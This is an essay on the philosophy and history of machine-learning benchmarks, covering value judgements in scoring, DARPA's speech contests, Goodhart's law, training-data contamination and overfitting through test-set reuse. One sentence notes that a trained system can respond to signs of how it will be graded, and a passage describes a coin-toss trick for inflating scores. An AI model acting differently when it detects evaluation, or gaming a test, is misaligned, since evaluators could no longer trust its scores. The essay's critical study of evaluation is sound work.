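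Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li are also closer to the traditional view than they appear. They think values should guide the choice of tasks and of the standards a valid test must meet, but that after those choices are made, researchers should evaluate the research using only epistemic values. For example, a company that picks a test because it cares about medical safety should still report the score when its own model fails. They disagree with the traditional view mainly about standards of evidence, where they side with Rudner.

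### What researchers chose to score

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined what researchers were scoring in a sample of 200 papers from leading language and computer vision conferences between 2017 and 2021. Of these, 195 evaluated a machine learning model. A paper could count in more than one row of this table.

| What the papers reported | Language (97 papers) | Vision (98 papers) | All (195 papers) |
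|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy or error rate | 47 | 29 | 76 |
| Results on test data like the training data | 78 | 97 | 175 |
| Results on test data of a different kind | 28 | 25 | 53 |
| Statistical significance of differences | 24 | 7 | 31 |
| Error bars or another measure of spread | 10 | 16 | 26 |

Only about one in eight of the surveyed papers indicated how much its scores might vary. None checked whether a system worked equally well for different groups of people, even though fairness was already a well-known concern in the field. The survey covers research from before chatbots became widespread, so these figures are historical, but many of the metrics are still in use.

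Hutchinson and colleagues list six assumptions behind treating accuracy as a sign that a model is fit for use. One is that all failures are equivalent. When a model is scored by accuracy, misreading the thousands on a cheque counts the same as misreading the pence, and labelling a photograph of a person as an animal counts the same as confusing two breeds of terrier. Few people would defend that as a moral view, and most researchers who report accuracy probably never considered it. Rudner warned that scientists who ignore the value judgements in their work still make them, but haphazardly. Hutchinson and colleagues also connect this use of accuracy with positivism, writing that evaluators who assume a single true label for each case implicitly adopt "a positivist stance" on knowledge.

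Choices about test conditions can also favour one kind of method over another. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2020) examines the rise of deep learning, which uses large networks of simple units loosely modelled on brain cells. Many people date this rise to 2012, when a deep learning system won the ImageNet challenge. Dotan and Milli point out that one method can do better with little data and another with a lot, so their performance curves cross, as the scores of models A and B do. ImageNet contains over 14 million pictures. If researchers had mostly compared methods on a few hundred examples, they might have favoured a different method.

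They conclude that such tests encode social and political values. Methods that need huge amounts of data and computing power favour the few organisations that can afford them, use a lot of energy and give people a reason to collect personal data. OpenAI estimated that the computing power used to produce leading results doubled about every two years before 2012, and every 3.4 months afterwards.

This argument shows that the choice of test had social consequences, but not that values affected whether anyone should accept the results. Someone who deplores the concentration of power in large companies can still agree that the 2012 system made fewer errors than its rivals on that test. Dotan and Milli have a better case against the broader conclusion that deep learning was simply the superior method. People who drew that conclusion had to treat performance with plentiful data as more important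 than performance with scarce data, low cost or ease of understanding.

### Can scientists leave the judgement to others?

Richard Jeffrey gave the most direct reply to Rudner in 1956. He argued that scientists should work out how probable each hypothesis is, given the evidence, and don't need to accept or reject any of them. Other people can then use the probabilities to decide what to do. For example, a chemist reports a 2% chance that a drug contains a lethal dose, and the health ministry decides whether that is too high. In Menon and Stegenga's terms, this moves the bifurcation point from the laboratory to the ministry.

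Rudner anticipated this objection. He answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 2%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was strong enough. Gregor Betz, who defended the value-free ideal in 2013, has a good response. Scientists can hedge their claims until everyone agrees that the evidence suffices. If 2% is controversial, they can give a range from 1% to 5%. If that is still controversial, they can call the danger "unlikely", or just list what might happen. Menon and Stegenga accept this but point out that a ministry can do much less with a list of possibilities than with a probability.

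Benchmark counts are an unusually favourable case for Jeffrey and Betz. The statement that model A got 40 answers wrong is precise, and where the answer key is clear, the scoring program is very unlikely to have miscounted. Hardly anyone, whatever their values, would demand more evidence before accepting the count. So evaluators can report it without the loss of precision that troubles climate scientists.

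Hoyningen-Huene (2023), in *Objectivity, Value-Free Science, and Inductive Risk*, objects that scientists cannot leave every decision to policy makers, because they have to act on hypotheses in their own laboratories. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. By one account, none of them put the chance above about one in three million. Odds that low would normally have been enough to treat the test as safe, but not when being wrong meant the end of life on earth.

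The example shows that scientists have to use moral values in deciding what to do, but it seems less damaging to Jeffrey's position than Hoyningen-Huene believes. The physicists could have multiplied a small probability by an enormous loss and decided to keep checking, without "accepting" that the atmosphere was safe. Their fear of the outcome justified examining the probability more carefully but not changing it.

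Hoyningen-Huene's main conclusion is that inductive risk does not harm objectivity. He argues that high stakes can make scientists demand more evidence than usual, but never less. This argument holds when scientists are free to suspend judgement, but not for Douglas's pathologists, who had to put each slide into one of two groups. If they demand more evidence before calling a slide benign, they must demand less before calling it cancerous.

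Isaac Levi replied in 1960 that scientists commit themselves to their profession's standards of inference, such as rejecting a hypothesis when a result would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Once they have, he argued, they need no further value judgements to decide which hypotheses to accept. An evaluator who runs AA-Omniscience is in this position, because the rules already set the penalty at 1. Levi's reply works for the individual scientist, but somebody still had to set the standard. Rudner quoted a remark in a statistics textbook that there was "nothing sacred" about the usual significance levels.

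The dispute continues over whether values must or should influence the conclusions that scientists draw. Elliott, in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, concludes that the ideal is very difficult to maintain in its traditional form. Stegenga, in *Bias in science can and must be exposed*, defends the ideal against Elliott.

In defending the ideal of value-free science, Menon and Stegenga accept for the sake of argument that scientists can never fully free their reasoning from values, and even that a value-free science would be undesirable, perhaps because its conclusions would be too hedged to use. They still think scientists should act as if value-free science were the goal. World peace may be impossible, but people can usefully pursue it by settling one conflict at a time. Scientists can likewise remove one bifurcation point at a time, by collecting stronger evidence or leaving a decision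 to someone else. One of Menon and Stegenga's reasons is the democratic principle that policy should reflect the values of citizens rather than those of a few experts. The same reason applies to a testing firm whose choice of penalty may affect which model millions of people use.

### Does publishing every metric rescue the value claim?

An evaluator who took this advice would publish the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers instead of announcing a winner, so that readers could apply their own penalty. The evaluator could also add that model A leads when $p$ is below 2/7 and model B leads when it is above. The quiz player and the pharmacist can both accept that statement. Artificial Analysis already does part of this by publishing separate rankings for right answers, hallucinations and the index.

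Sometimes the counts alone show which model is best. Suppose model C gets 60 right and 5 wrong and declines 35. It has as many right answers as A with fewer wrong ones, and more right answers than B with no more wrong ones, so it scores higher than both at any penalty above zero. If all wrong answers are equally bad, people with very different values can agree that C is the best of the three, and the value claim holds for the ranking as well as for the counts.

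But wrong answers may not be equally bad. C's five errors could all concern drug doses, while B's five concern football. To let readers weigh them, the evaluator would have to publish every question and answer, which makes it easier for developers to train on the test. The counts also come from models that received only one set of instructions. Under a heavier penalty, A might have declined the questions it was least sure of and done better than the formula predicts. The evaluator would need to test A under several penalties, or record how confident it was in each answer.

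Katie Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012) that scientists who advise governments cannot avoid value judgements, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. Evaluators have a similar problem when they report scores to customers who want to know which model to buy, because most customers will probably choose by whichever column the evaluators print first. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li think that single rankings can be appropriate because they simplify decisions, but add that there is "no value-neutral path to benchmarks with leaderboards".

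Publishing more results also cannot make up for questions the test left out. Artificial Analysis chose fields that matter to the economy and in which people increasingly use language models. The value-free ideal permits that choice, as long as the conclusion is about knowledge of those fields. A farmer who wants to know how often Gemini 4 Carbon is wrong about tractor repairs could read every answer in the test, apply any penalty, and still learn very little about that.

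## Why fixed rules replaced expert judgement

Once Artificial Analysis has set the penalty for a wrong answer, anyone who runs its scoring program on the same answers gets the same index. This satisfies the rule claim, which benchmarks seem to meet more easily than the other four claims. Most sciences judge work without such fixed rules. Biologists, for example, judge a paper over several years by building on it, failing to replicate it or ignoring it, rather than by giving it a score. Artificial intelligence researchers worked in roughly this way until the 1980s, when their main funder stopped trusting this kind of judgement.

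### Engineers who had to show their sums

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that the pressure to use numbers often came from public life rather than from their success in physics. Officials and professionals adopt strict numerical rules when outsiders stop taking their word for things. An unelected official is easily accused of bias, but a decision made by the numbers, Porter wrote, "has at least the appearance of being fair and impersonal".

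One of Porter's main cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. A 1936 law required the benefits of a federal flood-control project to exceed its costs, but left the engineers to decide how to count them. The engineers were not naturally inclined to standardise their method. Then railways and electricity companies that stood to lose business challenged their figures, as did the Bureau of Reclamation, a rival agency that built dams for irrigation. The Corps and the Bureau each produced analyses that favoured their own plans. Porter concluded that "political pressure and administrative conflict" turned cost-benefit analysis into a strict discipline.

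An invented dam shows what the two agencies had to argue about. It costs \$10 million and prevents \$400,000 of flood damage a year for 50 years. Engineers convert the future benefits into a present value with an interest rate $r$:

$$B = \sum_{t=1}^{50}\frac{400{,}000}{(1+r)^t}$$

At 2.5% the benefits come to about \$11.3 million, so the dam passes. At 5% they come to about \$7.3 million, and it fails. Two engineers who use the same rate will agree to the dollar, but the formula doesn't determine which rate to use or whether to count the pleasure of people who will go boating on the lake. A committee of federal agencies published common guidelines in 1950. The claim about rules holds for cost-benefit analysis only to the extent that somebody has settled such points beforehand.

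Porter compared the Corps with the French state engineers, who also calculated costs and benefits. The French engineers belonged to a secure elite and could use more discretion. He found something similar among particle physicists, who rely heavily on personal trust although their subject is highly mathematical. France and the United States differ in many other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Porter's thesis also doesn't address whether a rule gives right answers, only why people adopt it.

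### Drawings, photographs and trained eyes

Experts sometimes distrust their own judgement. In *Objectivity* (2007), Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison studied scientific atlases, the books of pictures that teach beginners what a plant, a skull or a brain recording looks like. They found three ideals that arose one after another.

Eighteenth-century naturalists aimed at truth to nature. A botanist examined many specimens and then guided an artist in drawing a plant that matched none of them exactly, because every real specimen had some accidental flaw.

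Mechanical objectivity became an ideal in the nineteenth century. It means letting a machine or a routine make the record, so that scientists' expectations don't affect it. The physicist Arthur Worthington, for example, spent years drawing the splashes of falling drops, which he saw for an instant by the light of a spark. He drew them as symmetrical, but when he photographed them in 1894, they were lopsided, and he realised that he had been dismissing the irregular ones as exceptions.

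A faithful record is little use to someone who can't tell which details matter, and in the twentieth century many scientists turned to trained judgement. Frederic and Erna Gibbs published an atlas of brain recordings in 1941 to train readers to recognise a disorder at a glance.

According to Daston and Galison, the newer ideals joined the older ones without abolishing them. MNIST draws on more than one of these ideals. Its scoring program is purely mechanical, but its creators also scaled and centred the digits, a little as a botanical artist might straighten a leaf. The textbook chapter *Datasets* adds that the original training data came from census employees and the test data from high school students. MNIST's creators mixed the two. This was sensible because the usual statistical argument requires training and test pictures from the same source, but MNIST no longer tests whether a system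 trained on the employees' handwriting can read the students'.

The exact procedure for making MNIST was then lost, and two researchers had to reconstruct it in 2019 by matching the dataset's images with the originals. For about twenty years, any laboratory could repeat the scoring exactly, even though nobody could recreate the dataset.

### Pierce's letter and DARPA's contests

DARPA, the American defence research agency, paid for much of the early work on artificial intelligence and at first relied heavily on trust. One of its early directors of computing research had the motto "Fund people, not projects!" Koch and Peterson (2024) report in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that programme managers in the 1980s often lacked the expertise to assess what they were funding. Researchers had an unspoken agreement not to embarrass each other in front of the managers, so the managers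 watched for nervous speakers and bored audiences.

John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, attacked speech recognition research in a 1969 letter. He compared the field's appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and wrote that most people working in it behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". His more serious complaint was that the work was "an experience, not an experiment", and so did not build up knowledge. A researcher would build an elaborate system that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and nobody could say what they had learned.

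Pierce was influential because he had supervised the team that developed the transistor. In *Fred Jelinek*, a 2010 obituary of the speech recognition pioneer, the linguist Mark Liberman recounts that after Pierce's letter, most American researchers either left the field or worked only on very limited problems for about a decade.

Pierce wanted engineers to wait until scientists understood speech, and he did not ask for benchmarks. Fred Jelinek, who joined IBM in 1972, answered the complaint differently. His group compared rival programs on the same recordings with a fixed, automatic measure, so they could learn something even from a failure. DARPA adopted this approach in the mid-1980s. Koch and Peterson credit a manager called Allen Sears with proposing it in 1985, while Liberman credits Charles Wayne, who started a new speech programme in 1986. Wayne ran the first contest in 1987. The competing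 teams shared training data and a measure of success, and NIST, the government's standards institute, acted as a neutral examiner. Liberman later called this arrangement the common task framework.

A standard measure for speech is the word error rate,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of words spoken, $S$ the number the program replaced with other words, $D$ the number it left out and $I$ the number it added. One sentence in TIMIT, a collection of recordings that DARPA funded, is "Don't ask me to carry an oily rag like that." A program that hears "the oily rag" has one word in ten wrong. So does a program that hears "Do ask me", though it has reversed the meaning.

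Researchers knew that counting words was crude, but it settled an argument that had gone on for years. Carnegie Mellon University entered a program built on expert-written rules. The company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as the output of a series of hidden states and calculates which words most probably produced the sounds. Many experts despised such methods. Linguists had called them "dumb engineering", and Liberman recalls a saying from MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory: "If you need to count higher than one, you've made a mistake." BBN's program won narrowly. The next year, with five more teams competing, the statistical approach won easily.

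### From first grade to a gambling game

At first hardly anyone liked the contests. Some officials objected that nobody could turn water into gasoline, no matter what they measured, and one researcher said it was like being back in first grade. Then, according to Liberman, people who had resented being tested twice a year began testing themselves every hour. Some groups joined without funding. Liberman later said that repeatedly adjusting a program and scoring it again was addictive, like a gambling game.

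Porter's thesis explains the beginning well, when the field was weak, its funder was suspicious and the rule came from outside. It explains the hourly tests less well, because nobody ordered them. In *State-of-the-Art*, Campolo (2025) uses Porter's account of distrust to explain how the discipline began, and Daston and Galison's idea of scientific self-mastery to explain how researchers came to want it. Researchers also enjoyed getting immediate, unambiguous feedback.

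Campolo suggests more broadly that benchmarks pacify disputes. Researchers had argued bitterly for decades about whether to imitate logic, the brain or something else. With a shared test, they could leave that question open and work on improving their scores. Campolo offers this as a hypothesis in a short commentary, without new data, and the 1987 contest only partly fits it. Besides calming the dispute, the scores showed which program transcribed speech better. They didn't settle whether the linguists were right about how language works, but researchers could now make progress without finding out.

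If strict rules are a sign of weakness, as Porter argues, machine learning should have relaxed them as it gained money and prestige. Instead, researchers came to rely on scores even more. Koch and Peterson suggest a reason in *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, the later version of their study. Deep learning systems are so opaque that other scientists can't easily judge one by studying how it works, so they rely mainly on its score. Porter might reply that machine learning never became a close community like particle physics, and kept taking in strangers who had no reputations to rely on.

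### Benchmarking as a sport

*AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) compares benchmarking to a sport, which strangers can join as long as everyone plays by the same rules. It uses this comparison to trace benchmarking through three cases about twenty years apart, the second of which is DARPA's contests.

The earliest case concerns handwriting recognition. Around 1960, W. H. Highleyman and L. A. Kamentsky of Bell Laboratories collected 1,800 characters from 50 people and tested other laboratories' methods on them. One method, with a reported accuracy of 78.4%, scored 19.6% on their data. Harder handwriting may explain some of the drop, but before there was common data, nobody could make the comparison. Highleyman then offered to post the data to anyone who paid for copying and shipping. Woody Bledsoe, one of the inventors of the method that scored 19.6%, trained it on characters from 40 of the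 writers and tested it on those from the other ten. This was probably the first recorded use of a held-out test set.

The latest case is the Netflix Prize. In 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered \$1 million to the first team that could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. This meant cutting the typical error from about 0.95 stars to about 0.86. More than 50,000 people from 186 countries competed, and reaching the target took almost three years. The winning entry combined 104 algorithms.

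Netflix never deployed the winning entry, because its engineers decided that the extra accuracy was not worth the work. Its business had also changed, because it had begun streaming films in 2007 and could now see what people watched, when they paused and when they stopped watching.

Orr and Kang treat this as a warning about leaderboards. No one could dispute who had won under Netflix's rule, but the winning entry was of little use to the company. The damage was small because Netflix's engineers judged separately what to use. A narrow rule does more harm when the score also settles the final decision, as it can when reviewers decide which papers to publish.

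### Did benchmarks narrow research?

Koch and Peterson think fixed rules did replace expert judgement in artificial intelligence. They distinguish organic evaluation, in which scientists gradually reach a view by weighing many qualities of a piece of work, from formal evaluation, in which a central authority picks one or two qualities and measures them. Most sciences use both, but in Koch and Peterson's account, artificial intelligence came to depend almost entirely on formal evaluation of a single quality, predictive accuracy.

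They interviewed 45 researchers, officials and executives, read archives, and analysed about 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018. To track five approaches, they searched the papers for keywords and estimated how quickly new work on each appeared. Deep learning took off in 2013, the year after it won the ImageNet challenge. Work on the other approaches stayed roughly level while the field grew, so their share shrank.

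Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, after farms that grow a single crop and are productive but lack variety. They argue that the field gained accuracy by giving up simplicity, efficiency and explanations people can follow. The way papers report results also changed. Early papers often included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples and so shows which methods learn well from little data. Most later papers have a table of accuracies with the best one in bold.

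The proposed mechanism is plausible. If reviewers mainly want a record score, the safest project is a small change to the model that holds the record. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power was "the path of least resistance". Some people who helped introduce scoring make similar complaints. Kenneth Church was a leading campaigner for statistical methods in the 1980s, but Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, argue that the chase for top scores displaces more promising work, including collaboration with other disciplines.

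However, the paper counts show only when researchers moved to deep learning, not why, and many may have moved because it solved their problems. Benchmarks had also been spreading since the late 1980s, and for about 25 years several families of methods flourished alongside them. Koch and Peterson argue that this was because theory and peer review still mattered and scarce computing power kept the methods' performance similar. Benchmarks were therefore one cause among several, along with graphics chips, huge datasets and the companies that could afford both.

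Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) make a related argument in *Position* by comparing ideas to biological traits. In exaptation, a trait that evolved for one purpose later serves another, as when bones from the jaws of early mammals' ancestors became part of the ear. Ideas can also find new uses, but only if someone keeps working on them while they look uncompetitive. Researchers had built neural networks for translation by 1997, for instance, but other statistical methods dominated for most of the next two decades. Lotfi and colleagues concede that benchmarks eventually showed neural networks to be the better method. This happened once the necessary computers and data were available, so it isn't clear how much sooner it could have happened under any system of evaluation.

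The comparison also has to count the research that experts discouraged when they were in charge. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book about what simple neural networks could not do, and by Koch and Peterson's account interest in such networks died for more than a decade. Pierce's letter that same year had much the same effect on speech recognition. Neither case involved a leaderboard. The 1987 contest, by contrast, rescued a method that experts had scorned.

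A defender of organic evaluation can still point out that experts disagree, so an idea that finds no support at MIT may find some at Stanford, whereas a common benchmark applies one standard everywhere. That uniformity seems to be the real danger of me-too science, and the danger is greater if few people set the standard. Researchers who studied some 400 institutions told AIhub that about 12 of those institutions had created the datasets that account for at least half of all dataset use in machine learning.

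### What quick agreement is worth

The statistician David Donoho, the best-known defender of the common task framework, wrote in 2017 that the fields where machine learning had succeeded were essentially those that had applied the framework systematically. In 2024 he described its wider benefit as "frictionless reproducibility", which comes from shared data and code and open contests. When a team announces a better method, a rival can download the data and code, check the result and start improving on it, perhaps on the same day.

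This directly answers Pierce's complaint that nobody built on anyone else's work. Liberman reports that speech recognition and machine translation became useful through many small improvements over several decades, without any major breakthrough. Even *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that accepts most of the objections, calls it undeniable that benchmarks have driven progress.

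Donoho's observation about successful fields doesn't prove that the framework caused their success. Problems with clear right answers are easier to score and may also be easier to solve. Benjamin Recht, whom Lotfi and colleagues quote, replied to Donoho that machine learning fixates on goals where it can make step-by-step progress and ignores the rest. The two views are compatible, since shared tests can bring very fast progress on the problems that have them while leaving other problems with little attention.

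Quick agreement also requires people to use the same test. According to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026), 63.2% of the benchmarks highlighted in 2025 model releases were highlighted by only one developer. Scores on those benchmarks may be perfectly reproducible, but they can't show which company's model is better. The companies are in roughly the same position as the Corps and the Bureau before the common guidelines, when each agency brought its own calculations.

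### Does a rule's origin count against it?

If Porter is right, researchers adopted fixed scoring largely to satisfy a suspicious funder. The method may still be sound, just as a company's audited accounts may be correct even though it hired the auditors because investors don't trust its managers. Reichenbach's distinction between how an idea arises and what justifies it applies to rules as well as theories.

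The statistical argument for scoring models on a held-out test set does not depend on why Bledsoe set aside ten writers, and it would be just as sound if DARPA had invented the practice for bad reasons.

The word error rate counts every word equally, but nothing in statistics implies that every word matters equally. Researchers used the measure because a computer could calculate it and everyone could accept it. That history doesn't refute the measure, but it gives users reason to look for separate evidence that a lower error rate means a more useful transcript. Pointing out that everybody uses the measure doesn't provide that evidence.

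A rule may also remain in use after its original purpose is gone. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* distinguishes benchmarks that guide the direction of research from those that certify what a system can do. DARPA mostly needed the first kind. A crude measure can show that this year's programs are better than last year's but provide little evidence about whether a hospital should rely on one to take dictation.

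Studying this history also recovers limits that people once knew about. Highleyman called his data an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard", and said that a proper standard would need more thought, but laboratories used it anyway. TIMIT's documentation describes its limits just as openly. Its 630 speakers were mainly employees of Texas Instruments, 70% were men and 578 were white, and its makers left speakers with foreign accents off the published disc. The scoring treated every program alike, but a good score was evidence of how well a program would work for only some of the people who would use it. Critics regard this as an injustice as well as an error.

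### Work without an answer key

Mechanical scoring needs something to compare an answer with. A scorer can check a transcript against the words the speaker read out, but an animation for a client's advertisement has no correct version. Orr and Kang point out that people want generated pictures to be varied and interesting, and that no label can specify these qualities.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, returns to expert judgement. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that a professional has already completed, in fields such as architecture and animation. People then judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. At first, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

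This is close to what Daston and Galison call trained judgement, though the judges work within fixed rules. Every agent gets the same projects, and every judge answers the same question. These rules can't guarantee that another panel would give the same verdicts, so evaluators need to test this by having several people judge the same work.

Such a test needs care, because judges can agree by luck. If two judges each pass a share $p$ of the projects at random, they will agree on a share

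$$A_{\text{chance}} = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

With $p$ at 2.5%, that is about 95%, because both judges say no to nearly everything. With $p$ at 41.3%, it is about 52%. Statisticians therefore often report how much of the possible improvement on chance the judges achieve:

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_{\text{chance}}}{1 - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

Here $A$ is the share of projects on which the judges actually agree. Judges who agreed on 96% of projects at the lower pass rate would have a $\kappa$ of only about 0.18. Judges who agreed on 90% at the higher rate would have a $\kappa$ of about 0.79, despite agreeing less often.

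A change of judges is unlikely to explain a rise from 2.5% to 41.3%, or a lead of twenty points over the next model. But if two models were one point apart, the choice of judges could easily decide which one came first.

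## When measuring changes what is measured

The independence claim requires that no measurement change the property it measures. A panel of judges can meet this requirement when it passes or fails a finished animation. But developers read the verdicts and build their next agents with them in mind. As a benchmark stays in use over the years, more of its scores come from systems that people built in response to earlier scores.

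### Bank accounts, patients and law schools

Social scientists knew this problem well before machine learning researchers did. In a 1975 argument about monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, said that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it to control something. For example, a government may notice that spending rises and falls with the money in certain bank accounts. If it restricts those accounts to hold spending down, banks and customers move the money into other kinds of account. People now usually quote Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

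The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effects" for cases in which people change in response to how others classify them, and experts then have to revise the classification. One of his examples was multiple personality disorder. As the diagnosis spread, patients and therapists learned what to expect, patients reported more personalities, and psychiatrists changed their account of the disorder. Hacking contrasted such cases with quarks, which behave the same way whatever physicists call them.

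Reactivity is a change in people or systems caused by measuring them. In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how American law schools responded to the rankings in the magazine U.S. News & World Report. Some schools moved applicants with low test scores into part-time programmes, which the ranking left out. Some temporarily hired their unemployed graduates to improve the schools' employment figures. A low rank could also be self-fulfilling, because good applicants went elsewhere and the school's figures fell the next year.

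The independence claim fails in two ways here. A school that moves weak applicants to evening classes raises its number without teaching any better, so the number no longer measures the property it was meant to measure. But the school itself changes when it loses its best applicants, and its lower number may then be quite accurate.

### Does a program react to its score?

A trained system is a file of stored numbers, and running it on the MNIST test pictures does not alter the file. The system cannot react to a low rank as a law school can, so the independence claim seems to hold for any single, finished system.

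The people around the system do react to its being measured. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 critical studies, some of which describe benchmarks as performative, meaning that they help shape the world they are supposed to describe. This is true, but it isn't always a criticism. DARPA started its speech contests to get researchers to change their programs. If a new program makes fewer errors both on the test and in people's homes, the measurement has changed what developers build and the score is still accurate.

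Reactivity does damage when a score improves much more than the ability it is meant to measure, but it can be hard to tell whether this has happened. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of an index that scores AI companies on how much they disclose. Scores jumped after the first edition, which the chapter attributes to companies learning which items the index counted rather than becoming more transparent. But a company that publishes an item it used to keep secret has become more transparent about that item. The index misleads only readers who assume that the company is now equally open about everything else.

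A benchmark score can become a poor measure of ability in four ways. Test questions can enter the training data, researchers can adjust their systems in response to repeated scores, companies can choose which results to publish, and a trained system can respond to signs of how it will be graded.

### Test questions in the training data

Language models train on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are also available. If a model has seen a question with its answer, it may give the right answer from memory. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose a model can solve a share $a$ of a test's questions unaided and has memorised a random share $c$ of the answers. Its score will be

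$$\text{score} = c + (1-c)\,a$$

A model that can solve 60% of the questions and has memorised 20% of the answers scores 68%. It will rank above a better model that can solve 65% and has memorised none.

Anyone who knew which questions had leaked could leave them out, but outsiders rarely know what a company trained on. The best-known dispute about this concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. In December 2024, OpenAI used it to advertise a new model, o3. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's creation and that the two companies had agreed to keep their partnership secret until o3's release. OpenAI had also promised, but only verbally, not to train on the problems. In January 2025, Epoch AI conceded that it should have been more open about the arrangement.

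Branford and Kraft write that behaviour like this invalidates the idea of evaluating AI, which seems too strong. Nothing in the case shows that OpenAI trained on the problems, and the score may have been sound. But the deal left other people without grounds for believing that it was, because the only evidence that nobody had trained on the test data was a private promise by the company that gained most from a high score.

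Developers can also prepare for a test without seeing its questions. Branford and Kraft describe a suspicion that developers reach high scores on SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark, by choosing training examples that closely resemble its tasks. It is hard to say whether this is cheating, since a student who works through past papers does learn something, though perhaps less than the grade suggests.

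In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt proposes training every model a little further on the same examples of a task before testing it, so that none has an advantage from earlier practice. This corrects for unequal practice, but the test then shows which model does best after equal preparation. That result is useful to an engineer who plans to train the model further, but a customer who will use the model as it is wants to know how well it does now, including any benefit from earlier practice.

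### A thousand looks at one test set

Test scores reveal a little about the test questions, even if nobody sees the questions. A researcher who repeatedly tries changes and keeps only those that raise the score is slowly fitting the system to the test set.

Statisticians can say how much this matters in the worst case. Let $\mathrm{acc}_S(f)$ be system $f$'s accuracy on a test set $S$ of $n$ items, and $\mathrm{acc}(f)$ its accuracy over everything the same source could supply. Suppose first that researchers finish $k$ systems before they score any of them. For each one, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two accuracies differ by more than $\varepsilon$. Adding up the $k$ chances gives

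$$P\Big(\max_{j \le k}\,|\mathrm{acc}_S(f_j) - \mathrm{acc}(f_j)| > \varepsilon\Big) \le 2k\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

The right-hand side is proportional to $k$ but shrinks exponentially with $\varepsilon^2$. A small increase in $\varepsilon$ therefore offsets a large increase in the number of systems, and the likely worst error grows only as $\sqrt{\log k / n}$.

The argument fails if each system depends on the scores of earlier ones. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a system chosen without any information about $S$, but every published score carries some. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) give $\sqrt{k/n}$ as the worst-case error for such adaptive choices. The table compares the two rates for a test set of 10,000 items, ignoring constants.

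| Systems scored | Fixed in advance: $\sqrt{\log k / n}$ | Each depends on earlier scores: $\sqrt{k/n}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.32 |

After a thousand systems, the error is about three percentage points in one case and 32 in the other.

A simple trick shows how scores alone can do this. Suppose half of the 10,000 pictures show cats and half show dogs. A cheat who has never seen them submits 1,000 answer sheets, each filled in by tossing a coin. By luck, some sheets score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. The cheat reverses every answer on the low-scoring sheets, so that all 1,000 are now slightly better than chance, at about 50.4% on average. The cheat then takes a majority vote of the sheets for each picture. The small advantages add up, and the combined sheet scores about 60%. On new pictures it would score 50%, because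 the cheat still knows nothing about cats or dogs.

Honest researchers don't work like this, and Feldman and colleagues note that there is little concrete evidence of serious overfitting from reuse of popular benchmarks with many classes. They found that this is partly because a single score gives less information about any one answer when there are more possible labels, so the number of submissions needed for a given amount of overfitting grows at least in proportion to the number of labels. When they attacked the 50,000 test pictures of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, starting from the predictions of a good existing model, their best method gained only about three percentage points from 5,000 submissions.

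Evaluators can reduce the danger further by revealing less. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents an algorithm that lets researchers check many adaptively chosen hypotheses against one held-out set and provably prevents overfitting to it. Methods of this kind add a little random noise to the answers. According to Feldman and colleagues, this lowers the worst-case error from $\sqrt{k/n}$ to roughly $k^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$. For a thousand systems and 10,000 items, the error falls from about 0.32 to 0.06. Another method, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin, so most of the coin-toss sheets would get no useful reply.

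These methods protect individual questions, but Stanford AIMS Lab points out that a developer can specialise in a benchmark's style and subject matter without learning anything about those questions. Releasing new questions every month doesn't prevent this if they always come from the same source. Each batch makes old leaks useless, but it also gives developers more examples of what the next batch will look like.

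### Publishing the best of 27 versions

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that began in 2023, does get new questions all the time. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed language models and votes for the better one. The organisers turn the votes into a score for each model with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking players from the results of their games. If models $i$ and $j$ have scores $s_i$ and $s_j$, the estimated probability that a visitor prefers $i$ is

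$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(s_i - s_j)/400}}$$

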